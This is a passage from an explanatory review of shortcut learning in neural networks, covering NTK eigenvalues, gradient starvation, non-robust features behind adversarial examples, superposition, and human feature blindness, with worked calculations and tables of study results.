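The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so researchers can use it to calculate how learning will proceed. They split the labels into patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, $\kappa$, that determines how fast the network learns it. With squared error, the fraction of a pattern still unlearned at time $t$ is $e^{-\kappa t}$, if time is scaled to account for the size of the training steps.

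These differences in speed can be large. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, by the time the network has learned 99% of the faster pattern, it has learned only about 37% of the slower one.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that shortcuts can correspond to the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analyse a linear network whose training examples form clusters, such as waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land and so on. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue for a cluster is

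$$\kappa = V + \pi m^2,$$

where $V$ is the average variance within clusters, $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the examples, and $m$ is the distance of its centre from the origin. Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. When most waterbirds appear on water, the network learns the directions of the matching clusters sooner than those of the exceptions.

Lim and colleagues also calculated the weight that a cluster's direction has at the end of training with squared error. Its size is

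$$\frac{\pi m}{V + \pi m^2}.$$

Suppose two clusters where bird and background match each hold 45% of the examples, two conflicting clusters each hold 5%, and $m = 1$ for all four. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 for a matching cluster and 0.09 for a conflicting one, a ratio of about five. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance almost disappears when examples within a cluster are nearly identical, which is why Lim and colleagues object to the earlier theory's assumption of small variation.

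This result is compatible with the finding that linear models are relatively unbiased, because the two studies measure different things. Hermann and colleagues subtract the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the model's, whereas Lim and colleagues calculate the total influence of each cluster. When exceptions are rare, the linear rule with the lowest average error also gives them little weight. Lim and colleagues also vary how common the shortcut is, which changes its predictivity as well as its availability. Their work therefore explains why common patterns are learned first, but doesn't isolate availability as cleanly as the artificial datasets do.

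They tested the idea on ResNet-18 with Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which most of the blond people are women. They looked at the network's predictions, worked out by hand a "shortcut label" that matched them, and found that this label aligned more closely with the quickly learned patterns than the true label did. Because they chose the shortcut label after seeing the predictions, this doesn't show that they could have used the kernel to identify the shortcut in advance. In a separate test, they put a patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits and enlarged it from 1 to 7 pixels across. The patch's measured availability rose with its size, much as it did with the circles.

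### Gradient starvation

A feature that the network learns first can also slow down the learning of others. The clearest case involves the logistic loss, a standard loss function for classification:

$$\text{loss} = \log(1 + e^{-\gamma}).$$

The margin $\gamma$ is positive when the network classifies an example correctly and grows as the output becomes more confident. In each training step, the adjustment that an example calls for is multiplied by $1/(1 + e^{\gamma})$:

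| Margin | State of the example | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | confidently wrong | 0.982 |
| 0 | undecided | 0.5 |
| 2 | correct | 0.119 |
| 4 | confidently correct | 0.018 |

Suppose a network learns to recognise cows by the grass, and its margin on photographs of cows on grass reaches 4. Each of those photographs now provides only about one twenty-eighth of the signal it provided at the start (0.018 against 0.5). The photographs also show the cow's shape, which is no harder to learn than before, but learning it would now correct little error.

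Pezeshki and colleagues analysed an effect called gradient starvation in a 2021 paper. Hermann and colleagues describe the paper as an account of how training can pick up some predictive features but miss other relevant ones.

Exceptions can counteract starvation if they are common enough. In the table, a photograph of a cow on sand, which the network confidently misclassifies, has a multiplier of 0.982, about 55 times that of a cow on grass. With one such exception for every 55 ordinary photographs, the two groups have about equal total weight. With one in every thousand, the ordinary photographs still outweigh the exceptions by about 18 to 1.

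Starvation explains how a feature's early advantage lasts, but not which feature gets it. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones, partly explains that. According to Hermann and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Shah and colleagues (2020) and Hermann and Lampinen (2020) both found that networks favour features linearly related to the label over features that need a nonlinear transformation. Hermann and Lampinen also found that networks sometimes favoured the simpler feature even when it was less predictive. When two image features were equally predictive, the network usually favoured the one that was easier to read out linearly from the untrained network.

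Simplicity and availability overlap, but they are not the same. A deeply nested feature is both complicated and hard to extract. However, amplifying a feature makes networks rely on it more without making it simpler. Simplicity bias therefore doesn't explain the effects of size in the circle and square pictures, where both features were plain colours.

The logistic loss isn't the only cause of shortcut bias either. Hermann and colleagues still found the bias in networks trained with squared error. Lim and colleagues examined a remedy that penalises large outputs to stop the network's margins from growing indefinitely. They proved that as the penalty becomes very strong, a linear network's decision rule approaches the one it would learn with squared error. That rule still gives more weight to the larger clusters, so controlling the margin changes the balance between features but doesn't remove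 the advantage of a common shortcut.

### A proof for one task

Most theories of shortcut learning simplify the network or the training procedure so much that the network can't develop new features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small two-layer network with ReLU units that does develop them. The network is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of updating a network on small random batches of examples.

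Each input is a list of $d$ entries, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two entries differ and $-1$ if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone helps predict the label, which is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ whatever that entry's value. The third entry, the spurious feature, equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases, and the network can use it directly. The remaining entries are random noise.

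LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three stages:

- **Alignment.** In a very short opening stage, each hidden unit's weight on the third entry takes the sign that makes the unit push the output towards the spurious answer.
- **Rapid growth.** The weights on the third entry then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule can grow at a similar proportional rate, but they receive a much smaller additional push, by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 entries, that is about 100 times smaller. By the end of this stage, the network's answer depends on the third entry for almost every input.
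- **Suppression.** For most of training, the network is already confident about the ordinary examples. Growth of the spurious feature slows, but gradient starvation now suppresses the XOR rule, and the suppression strengthens as the margins increase.

The main theorem concerns the point at which the same kind of network would have learned XOR if there had been no spurious feature. By then, as $d$ increases, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. The network had enough examples to learn the correct rule but learned the shortcut instead.

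The proof covers only very strong correlations, because it requires the share of exceptions to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. It also concerns one artificial task and a shallow network. Within those limits, it shows that ordinary training is enough to produce this failure, without any fault in the optimiser or shortage of data for the core feature.

### Where the shortcut sits in the network

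The layers of a larger network can contribute to a shortcut in different ways. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied four types of image network pretrained on ImageNet and divided each into six blocks of layers. They used three shortcuts: a faint handwritten digit in the corner of a small photograph, the background in Waterbirds, and gender as a clue to hair colour in CelebA.

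Each task had a clean training set, in which the spurious feature did not help predict the label, and a skewed one. In the strongest version of the skewed set, 127 of every 128 clean images were replaced with images whose spurious feature matched the label. Training on the skewed set raised ResNet-18's error rate on clean Waterbirds pictures from 2.1% to 18.2%.

Tsoy and Konstantinov then built hybrid networks to see which blocks caused the additional errors. Some hybrids had early blocks trained on clean data and later blocks trained on skewed data. If the errors disappeared, the skewed network must have encoded the spurious feature in its early blocks. Other hybrids had early blocks trained on skewed data and later blocks on clean data. Any remaining errors showed that the early blocks had lost some information about the core feature, a loss the researchers call forgetting.

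They conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deeper layers mostly forget the core one. The detailed results vary by network and by feature. For the digit in the corner, the second and third blocks of a vision transformer accounted for about 80% of the encoding, but in an older convolutional network the fourth block alone accounted for 72%. For gender in CelebA, the fifth of the six blocks accounted for about 60% in all four networks. Shortcuts aren't always encoded in shallow layers, probably because networks need more processing to extract gender from a face than to detect a mark in the corner.

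The results for forgetting were more consistent. At the strongest skew, the final layer accounted for 67–88% of it in every combination of network and dataset. Training only that layer on clean data would have removed this share of the additional errors, even with all the earlier blocks trained on skewed data. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, that is about 11 of the 16 percentage points. "Forgetting" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because much of the information about the bird was still present just before the final layer, which made little use of it. Last-layer retraining, a method for reducing shortcut reliance, depends on this remaining information.

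In the opposite hybrid, a Waterbirds network with clean-trained early blocks, training the final layer on skewed data caused almost none of the additional errors. The final layer relied on the background only when the earlier layers had made it easy to use. This fits the general account of availability, although here the network's own earlier layers make the feature available.

### Whether longer training undoes the preference

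Networks often learn a shortcut first and the core feature later, so longer training can be enough to make them rely on the core feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* describes an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. The network learned the colour quickly, but later in training it relied mainly on the digit itself.

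LaBonte and Muthukumar found the same in simulations of the XOR task when exceptions were common enough. As the network became confident in the shortcut, its errors on the exceptions had more and more influence on training. Eventually the weights on the spurious feature began to shrink, and some hidden units learned the XOR rule.

A simplified version of their model shows how strongly this depends on the share of exceptions, $\lambda$. If the network uses only the shortcut, its margin stops growing at

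$$\gamma^* = \log\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\right),$$

the point at which the pull from ordinary examples balances the pull from exceptions. The core feature then grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. The last column below gives the time it takes to overtake the shortcut if it starts with a strength of 0.01, relative to the case with 10% exceptions.

| Exceptions | Margin where the shortcut stops growing | Growth rate of the core feature | Relative time to overtake |
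|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.396 | 1 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.091 | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.014 | 32 |

These times come from an idealised calculation for a single hidden unit, so they illustrate the trend but can't predict how long a real network would need. When the shortcut has no exceptions, as in the cow and camel pictures, the core feature never has to overtake it.

The amount of randomness in training may matter too. In the coloured-digit experiments of *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, while adding random noise to the images increased it. The paper's theory links full-batch training, which uses every example in each step, with shortcuts, and SGD with core features. The XOR proof, in which SGD learns the shortcut, apparently conflicts with this but rests on different assumptions. It starts from random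 weights and concerns cases where exceptions are extremely rare, whereas the game-theoretic analysis assumes that the network has already formed separate groups of units for the core feature and the shortcut. Smaller batches may therefore help a network that has already begun to learn the core feature, without ensuring that a network starts to learn it.

In the XOR simulations, LaBonte and Muthukumar drew new examples for every batch, so the network could deal with the exceptions only by learning something general. In real training, a developer with a fixed dataset usually shows the network the same exceptions many times, so it can memorise them. The network can use the shortcut for most examples and incidental details for the rest, which brings the training loss close to zero without teaching it the core feature. Lim and colleagues note that networks can fit training examples that lack the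 shortcut and still do poorly on new ones. BERT likewise followed the word-overlap rule on HANS even though its training data contained some counterexamples.

Even when a network learns the core feature, it can keep the shortcut. In the XOR simulations with more exceptions, the hidden units split into one group that used the XOR rule and another that used the spurious entry. The second group shrank as exceptions became more common but did not disappear.

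## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People can see a copyright tag or a hospital's metal marker once someone points it out. Networks also use patterns that people can't make out even when they know the patterns are there. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. For example, a network may label an altered picture of a bear "truck", although a person still sees the bear with at most some faint noise.

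Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes that cause these errors often alter features that predict the label, including on new photographs. Many researchers had treated the errors as malfunctions caused by the huge number of possible images or by accidents in the training set.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

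Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some positive $\rho$

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the most damaging change that the rules allow, so that for some positive $\gamma$

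$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the image, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, and "inf" selects the worst one for each image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be very useful but not robust. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number averages $+0.03$ in cat pictures and $-0.03$ in dog pictures, with independent random variation of about 1 around that average. Nobody could see such a small difference, but adding up all 3,072 numbers cancels most of the variation, and the sign of the total gives the right animal about 95% of the time. If someone shifts every number by 0.06 towards the other animal's average, the sign is right only about 5% of the time.

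Suppose a second feature, such as how pointed the ears are, averages $+1.66$ for cats and $-1.66$ for dogs, with the same variation. It also identifies the right animal about 95% of the time. If an allowed change can shift it by only 0.06, its accuracy hardly falls. Both features have a usefulness of about 0.86, but the worst allowed change lowers this to $-0.86$ for the total and $+0.83$ for the ears.

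Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes to the input are allowed. People choose these changes, usually ones they would not notice, which is why Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon.

### Why ordinary training does not distinguish them

The simplest loss function in this framework is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot \left(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\right)\right],$$

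where $w_f$ is the weight on each feature and $b$ is a constant. A feature reduces this loss in proportion to its correlation with the label. Nothing in the formula depends on whether people can see the feature or how easily someone could reverse it, so the total and the ears in the example are equally good.

For each training image, adversarial training searches for the allowed change that increases the loss most, then trains the network on the altered image with the correct label. Relying on a feature that such changes can reverse now increases the loss, so the network learns to rely on it less.

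### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else predicted the label:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class. In one version the target was random. In the other it depended on the true class, so that every dog, for instance, had the same wrong target.
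3. They altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to the target class.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

To a person, the new training set looks like normal pictures with wrong labels. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet with nine classes.

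| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on restricted ImageNet. The new networks scored far higher on unaltered photographs, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict their classes.

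The version with fixed targets is the harder test. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will call ordinary dogs "cats". If it does the same for every class, it will get almost every test picture wrong. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the network must often have given more weight to the invisible pattern than to the visible shape.

These figures show what non-robust features can do when other features are useless or misleading, but not how much a normally trained network relies on non-robust ones.

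The result may also explain why an image designed to fool one network often fools others. If several networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, changing those features should affect all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images and found that the ones that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

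### Leakage from visible features

In a 2019 response in the online journal Distill, Gabriel Goh argued that the random-target experiment might not have removed visible features completely. A small change towards "cat" could also make an image slightly more cat-like in visible ways, and a network could learn from that. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Goh found that this leakage could produce a small amount of test accuracy. Leakage can't explain the fixed-target result, because the visible features in that experiment point mostly to the wrong class.

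Goh also pointed out that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust without containing any fragile pattern that predicts the label. Suppose someone adds a robust, useful feature to a fragile one unrelated to the label. The sum is useful because of the first part, and non-robust because an attacker can reverse it through the second. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that such features would not produce their results. An attack on the sum would change only the irrelevant part, and a network trained on that part would learn nothing about ordinary photographs.

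### Adversarial examples that contain no useful feature

In another response in Distill, Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't involve non-robust features. He designed changes to images that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. When he relabelled these images and trained a new network on them, it didn't learn to classify ordinary images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. With ordinary adversarial changes, test accuracy was 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. With changes that didn't fool other networks, it was 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. Crawford and colleagues call the second kind of adversarial example a "bug" because it exploits a flaw in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes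 and claimed only that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

To find out how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting values. They measured how much each successful attack on the original network changed the average output of the copies. A score near 0 means the attack hardly changed that output, which suggests a bug. A score of 1 means the attack changed it as much as replacing the picture with a real one from the other class would.

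The smallest attacks often exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly exploit features that other networks share. When attacks could change each pixel's brightness by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, 51.4% of the successful ones scored below 0.05. When they could change it by up to 8, only 0.1% did. The measure assumes that networks with different starting values learn the same features, so it would wrongly count a real feature as a bug if only one network had learned it. Crawford and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, and that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuum.

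Two other results support the distinction. The researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured adversarial images, as they had done with images during training. The network kept its wrong answer 95.1% of the time for ordinary adversarial images, but returned to the correct answer 85.7% of the time for those designed not to fool other networks.

The second result comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks parameter values where small adjustments barely affect the loss. It cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.05 from 51.4% to 9.2% at the smallest size. But the average change needed to alter the network's features remained about 3 brightness levels, compared with about 13 after adversarial training. The method seems to remove many of the bugs while leaving the network just as reliant on non-robust features.

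### Images with the invisible features removed

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from a training set. They trained a network adversarially, so that it relied mainly on robust features. For each training image, they recorded the activity in the network's second-to-last layer, the numbers from which it computes its output. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activity, and gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Features that the robust network did not rely on should no longer predict the label, because the starting image was unrelated to that label.

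They called these images "robustified". An ordinary network trained on them was accurate on normal photographs and was also harder to fool. When the researchers built images in the same way from an ordinary network, training on them gave good accuracy but almost no resistance to attack. Crawford and colleagues obtained these figures when they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy when each value can change by 3 | Accuracy when each value can change by 8 |
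|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, on images built from an ordinary network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on robustified images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Changing only the training data raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 3.7% to 42.2%. This is good evidence that some of the vulnerability comes from patterns in the data. But the network trained on robustified images was far easier to fool than the adversarially trained one, and under the larger attack it was barely more accurate than a network trained in the ordinary way.

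There are two explanations for this gap. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found weak robustness under a stronger attack, and conclude in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the data may not be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues considered whether bugs could account for the difference, but found that most of the successful larger attacks changed features that other networks shared. They argue instead that the robustified images still contain non-robust features, which the new network learned again. To check this, they used the new network to build another set of images. These looked much like images built from an ordinary network, which suggests that the new network again relied on patterns people can't recognise.

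### Transfer to other training methods

Li and colleagues object that a feature can be useful for supervised learning, where the network learns from labels, without being useful more generally. They tested three methods that learn from images without labels: matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. After training with each method, they fitted a linear classifier to what the network had learned and compared its accuracy with what the same method reached on ordinary images.

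On CIFAR-10, training on robustified images gave at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy with every method. Training on images containing only non-robust features worked well in supervised learning but gave just 31% of the ordinary accuracy with the worst method. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained with different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and not "real" features.

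Whether these patterns count as real features depends on the definition. Li and colleagues require a feature to work across training methods, while Ilyas and colleagues require it only to predict labels. A faint pattern that only helps separate cats from dogs is of little use to a network trained to fill in missing patches. The results therefore show that a network's training goal affects which invisible patterns it learns. They don't undermine the finding that supervised networks can classify ordinary photographs using those patterns.

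### Links between invisible and visible patterns

Non-robust features could be statistical quirks of a dataset, unrelated to the object in the picture. They could also be small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which mean little on their own. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested for the second possibility in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*.

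They trained networks on relabelled images, as in the original experiment, so that the networks would learn only non-robust features. They then tested the networks on robustified images. If the non-robust features were unrelated quirks, those images should not have contained them, and the networks should have done no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, the random-target network scored 21–23% on the robustified images, where guessing would give 10%. The fixed-target network, which rules out leakage as an explanation, scored 11–14%. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing would give 11%, the fixed-target network scored 22–24%. Springer and colleagues conclude that some non-robust features are entangled with patterns that people recognise.

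The CIFAR-10 result for fixed targets is only slightly above chance, although misleading visible features would lower the score. The argument also assumes that robustified images contain only robust features, and the 2026 experiments cast doubt on this. If the procedure leaves unrelated quirks in the images, a network could use those instead. Crawford and colleagues still take the same view of entanglement, because it would explain why non-robust features are so hard to remove.

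### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space those numbers define. A layer with 512 numbers has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more features than that if their directions are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition.

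Overlap has a cost, called interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, and each direction has length 1, a layer's reading for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

A feature's reading is its real strength plus interference from other active features. Few features are active in an ordinary image, so the interference is usually small. An attacker can make it large by slightly activating many features at once. If 100 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1, activating each with a strength of 0.1 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the "cat" reading. The cat feature itself would add the same amount at a strength of 1, yet none of the 100 features needs to be related to cats.

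In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small neural networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

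Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect in a real image classifier, ResNet-18, because nobody knows how to directly change the amount of superposition in such a network. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a limited number of features. It made smaller errors on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results are consistent with their explanation, but neither shows how much of the vulnerability is caused by superposition.

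In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) predicted what attacks would look like from the overlaps. In an artificial classification task, they used the stored directions to calculate the most effective change to an input. A standard attack found very similar changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had enough room to store every class separately, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

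The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were uncorrelated, networks with different starting values arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs from CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer before the final decision. They used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers, and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The strongest result therefore comes from a severely constrained network, which classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the wider version.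 The researchers found a similar pattern without a narrow layer when they used strong weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) to make the network use fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

Superposition and non-robust features can both contribute to how easily a network is fooled. Ilyas and colleagues explain which patterns in the data a network can learn, and superposition explains how storing them makes the network more vulnerable. The two accounts differ about what makes a feature fragile. In the superposition account, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. To explain the relabelling experiment, Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the altered images activate interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images,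 but they don't test this.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network discard non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store. In a small artificial network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak ones. The set-up made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the size of the attack depended on the input as a whole. At a typical setting, the attack could be about six times as large as the highest value a weak feature could take. The network also reconstructed its input instead of classifying it, so the experiment illustrates the proposed explanation but doesn't show that it holds in image classifiers.

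### Small effects on human choices

People may be somewhat sensitive to these patterns. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether changes designed to fool networks also affect human choices. Participants judged what the pictures looked like to them, rather than guessing what label a machine would give a strange image.

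In the first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between its true class and the class the researchers had altered it towards. For comparison, they also saw pictures with the same pattern of changes turned upside down, which has little effect on networks. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) when the pattern was the right way up. But the changes were large, up to 32 brightness levels, and may have hidden parts of the picture that people needed to identify it.

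The next three experiments used changes of 2 to 16 levels and had no time limit. Each participant saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as "cat". Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not determine the choice.

| Experiment | The two versions | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected by chance |
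|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Altered to look more, or less, like its own class to a network | 389 | 3–5 points |
| 3 | Altered towards another class, or with the same changes mirrored left to right | 396 | 5–7 points |
| 4 | Altered towards one wrong class, or towards a different one | 389 | 5–7 points |

The ranges are again 95% confidence intervals. The fourth experiment is the most informative because the researchers asked two questions about the same pair of images. For example, people might have to choose the more cat-like of two versions of an omelette, and later the more truck-like one. Their choices changed with the question, which would not have happened if they had just preferred the sharper or less distorted version.

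The changes affected people much less than they affected networks. At the smallest change, 2 levels, people in the fourth experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to create the changes did so 85.3% of the time. People made relatively few errors when they classified single pictures with changes of up to 16 levels, so the changes had not made the objects look like something else.

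The type of network used to create the changes also affected people's choices. In a fifth experiment, 396 people compared pictures changed using a convolutional network with pictures changed using a network based on self-attention, the mechanism used in transformers. They more often chose the self-attention version as the one that looked like the target class, and the difference was large relative to the variation between participants (Cohen's d = 0.91). The self-attention network's changes followed the edges in the pictures more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

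Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This fits the idea that some non-robust features are connected to patterns people recognise. However, the researchers designed most of their pictures to fool several networks at once, which favours features that networks share over bugs specific to one network. The results therefore give little reason to think that people are also sensitive to such bugs.

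## Why people overlook patterns that models learn

People also overlook features they can see clearly, even when those features predict the label better than the ones they use. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) showed this in *Feature blindness* by having both people and networks sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into five categories.

### Unfamiliar objects with two clues

Each object consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background. The patches formed five straight segments, and the layout of the segments gave the object its shape. Every category had its own shape. It also had an extra feature, which depended on the experiment:

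- a patch of a particular colour in a particular place
- a segment of a particular colour
- the average size of the patches
- the colour of the whole object

Other details varied from picture to picture, so none of them revealed the category. Each experiment had 25 participants. They saw a picture for one second, chose a category and then learned whether they were right. They saw 300 training pictures in all, and after every 60 they took a test on 40 new pictures without feedback.

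The tests mixed four kinds of picture. A participant's scores across the four reveal which feature that person is using:

| Test picture | Uses shape | Uses the extra feature | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and extra feature agree | high | high | high |
| Shape and extra feature conflict | high | low | medium |
| Shape only | high | low | high |
| Extra feature only | low | high | high |

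An answer counted as correct if it matched the shape, except in the last row, where there was no shape to match.

Malhotra and colleagues also calculated what a learner with no prior preferences would do. For each category, this ideal learner counts how often each value of a feature appears in training. If value $k$ appeared $N_k$ times, the learner estimates its probability in that category as

$$\frac{N_k + 1}{\sum_v (N_v + 1)},$$

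where the sum covers every possible value of the feature. Suppose a participant has seen 60 pictures from each category, and all 60 in one category had shape A, one of five possible shapes. The estimate for shape A is 61/65, or about 0.94, in that category and 1/65, or about 0.015, in each of the others. The learner does the same for the extra feature and multiplies the results. It therefore uses every reliable clue, whether the clue is a shape or a single patch.

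### What people and the network used

When shape and an extra feature both predicted the category perfectly, people averaged 70–89% correct on pictures where the two agreed. In the patch, segment and size experiments, they followed shape when the features conflicted. On pictures with only the extra feature, they scored 20–24%, where guessing would give 20%.

For their main network, Malhotra and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the new objects. It made some use of shape in three of the four experiments, but it relied more on the extra feature in all four. Two other convolutional networks showed the same pattern, as did a network trained from scratch.

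The researchers then made shape less predictive by scattering the segments at random in 20% of the training pictures. Shape now indicated the category in only 80% of the pictures, while the extra feature still indicated it in all of them. People kept using shape in the patch, segment and size experiments, and their scores on the extra feature alone stayed at chance (18–24%). The network switched almost entirely to the extra feature, and in most experiments its score on shape alone fell close to chance.

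People had little reason to look for a better rule, because someone who went by shape and guessed whenever the segments were scattered would still get about 84% of the training pictures right. None of the tests during training showed people switching features, and Malhotra and colleagues infer that people kept using a feature as long as it brought enough reward.

The only extra feature that competed with shape was overall colour. When both were perfectly predictive, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When shape was the weaker clue, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. This difference is what we would expect if people favour the more predictive clue, but with 25 people in each group it could be due to chance. Each group's average scores looked like those of a learner using both clues, although most individuals used only one.

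### When shape gives no help

People might have missed the extra features only because shape distracted them. To test this, Malhotra and colleagues scattered the segments in every picture, which left the extra feature as the only clue. Groups of 10 people each trained on 500 pictures.

| Only clue to the category | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole object | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
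| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Place and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four patterns. People learned overall colour within about 100 pictures and patch size more slowly, but they showed no measurable learning of the segment or the patch. Competition from shape therefore can't explain why they failed to learn those two.

People do not seem to overlook these patterns just because they don't know what to look for. In a further experiment, the researchers told new participants which feature mattered, showed them examples with it highlighted, raised the viewing time to three seconds and offered more money. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the earlier ones, and people still scored at chance on the segment and the patch.

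Poor eyesight doesn't explain the failures either. In a pilot study, people looked at a highlighted patch and then tried to click on the same position in a second picture. Their typical error was only a quarter of a patch's width.

### Memory, habit and experience

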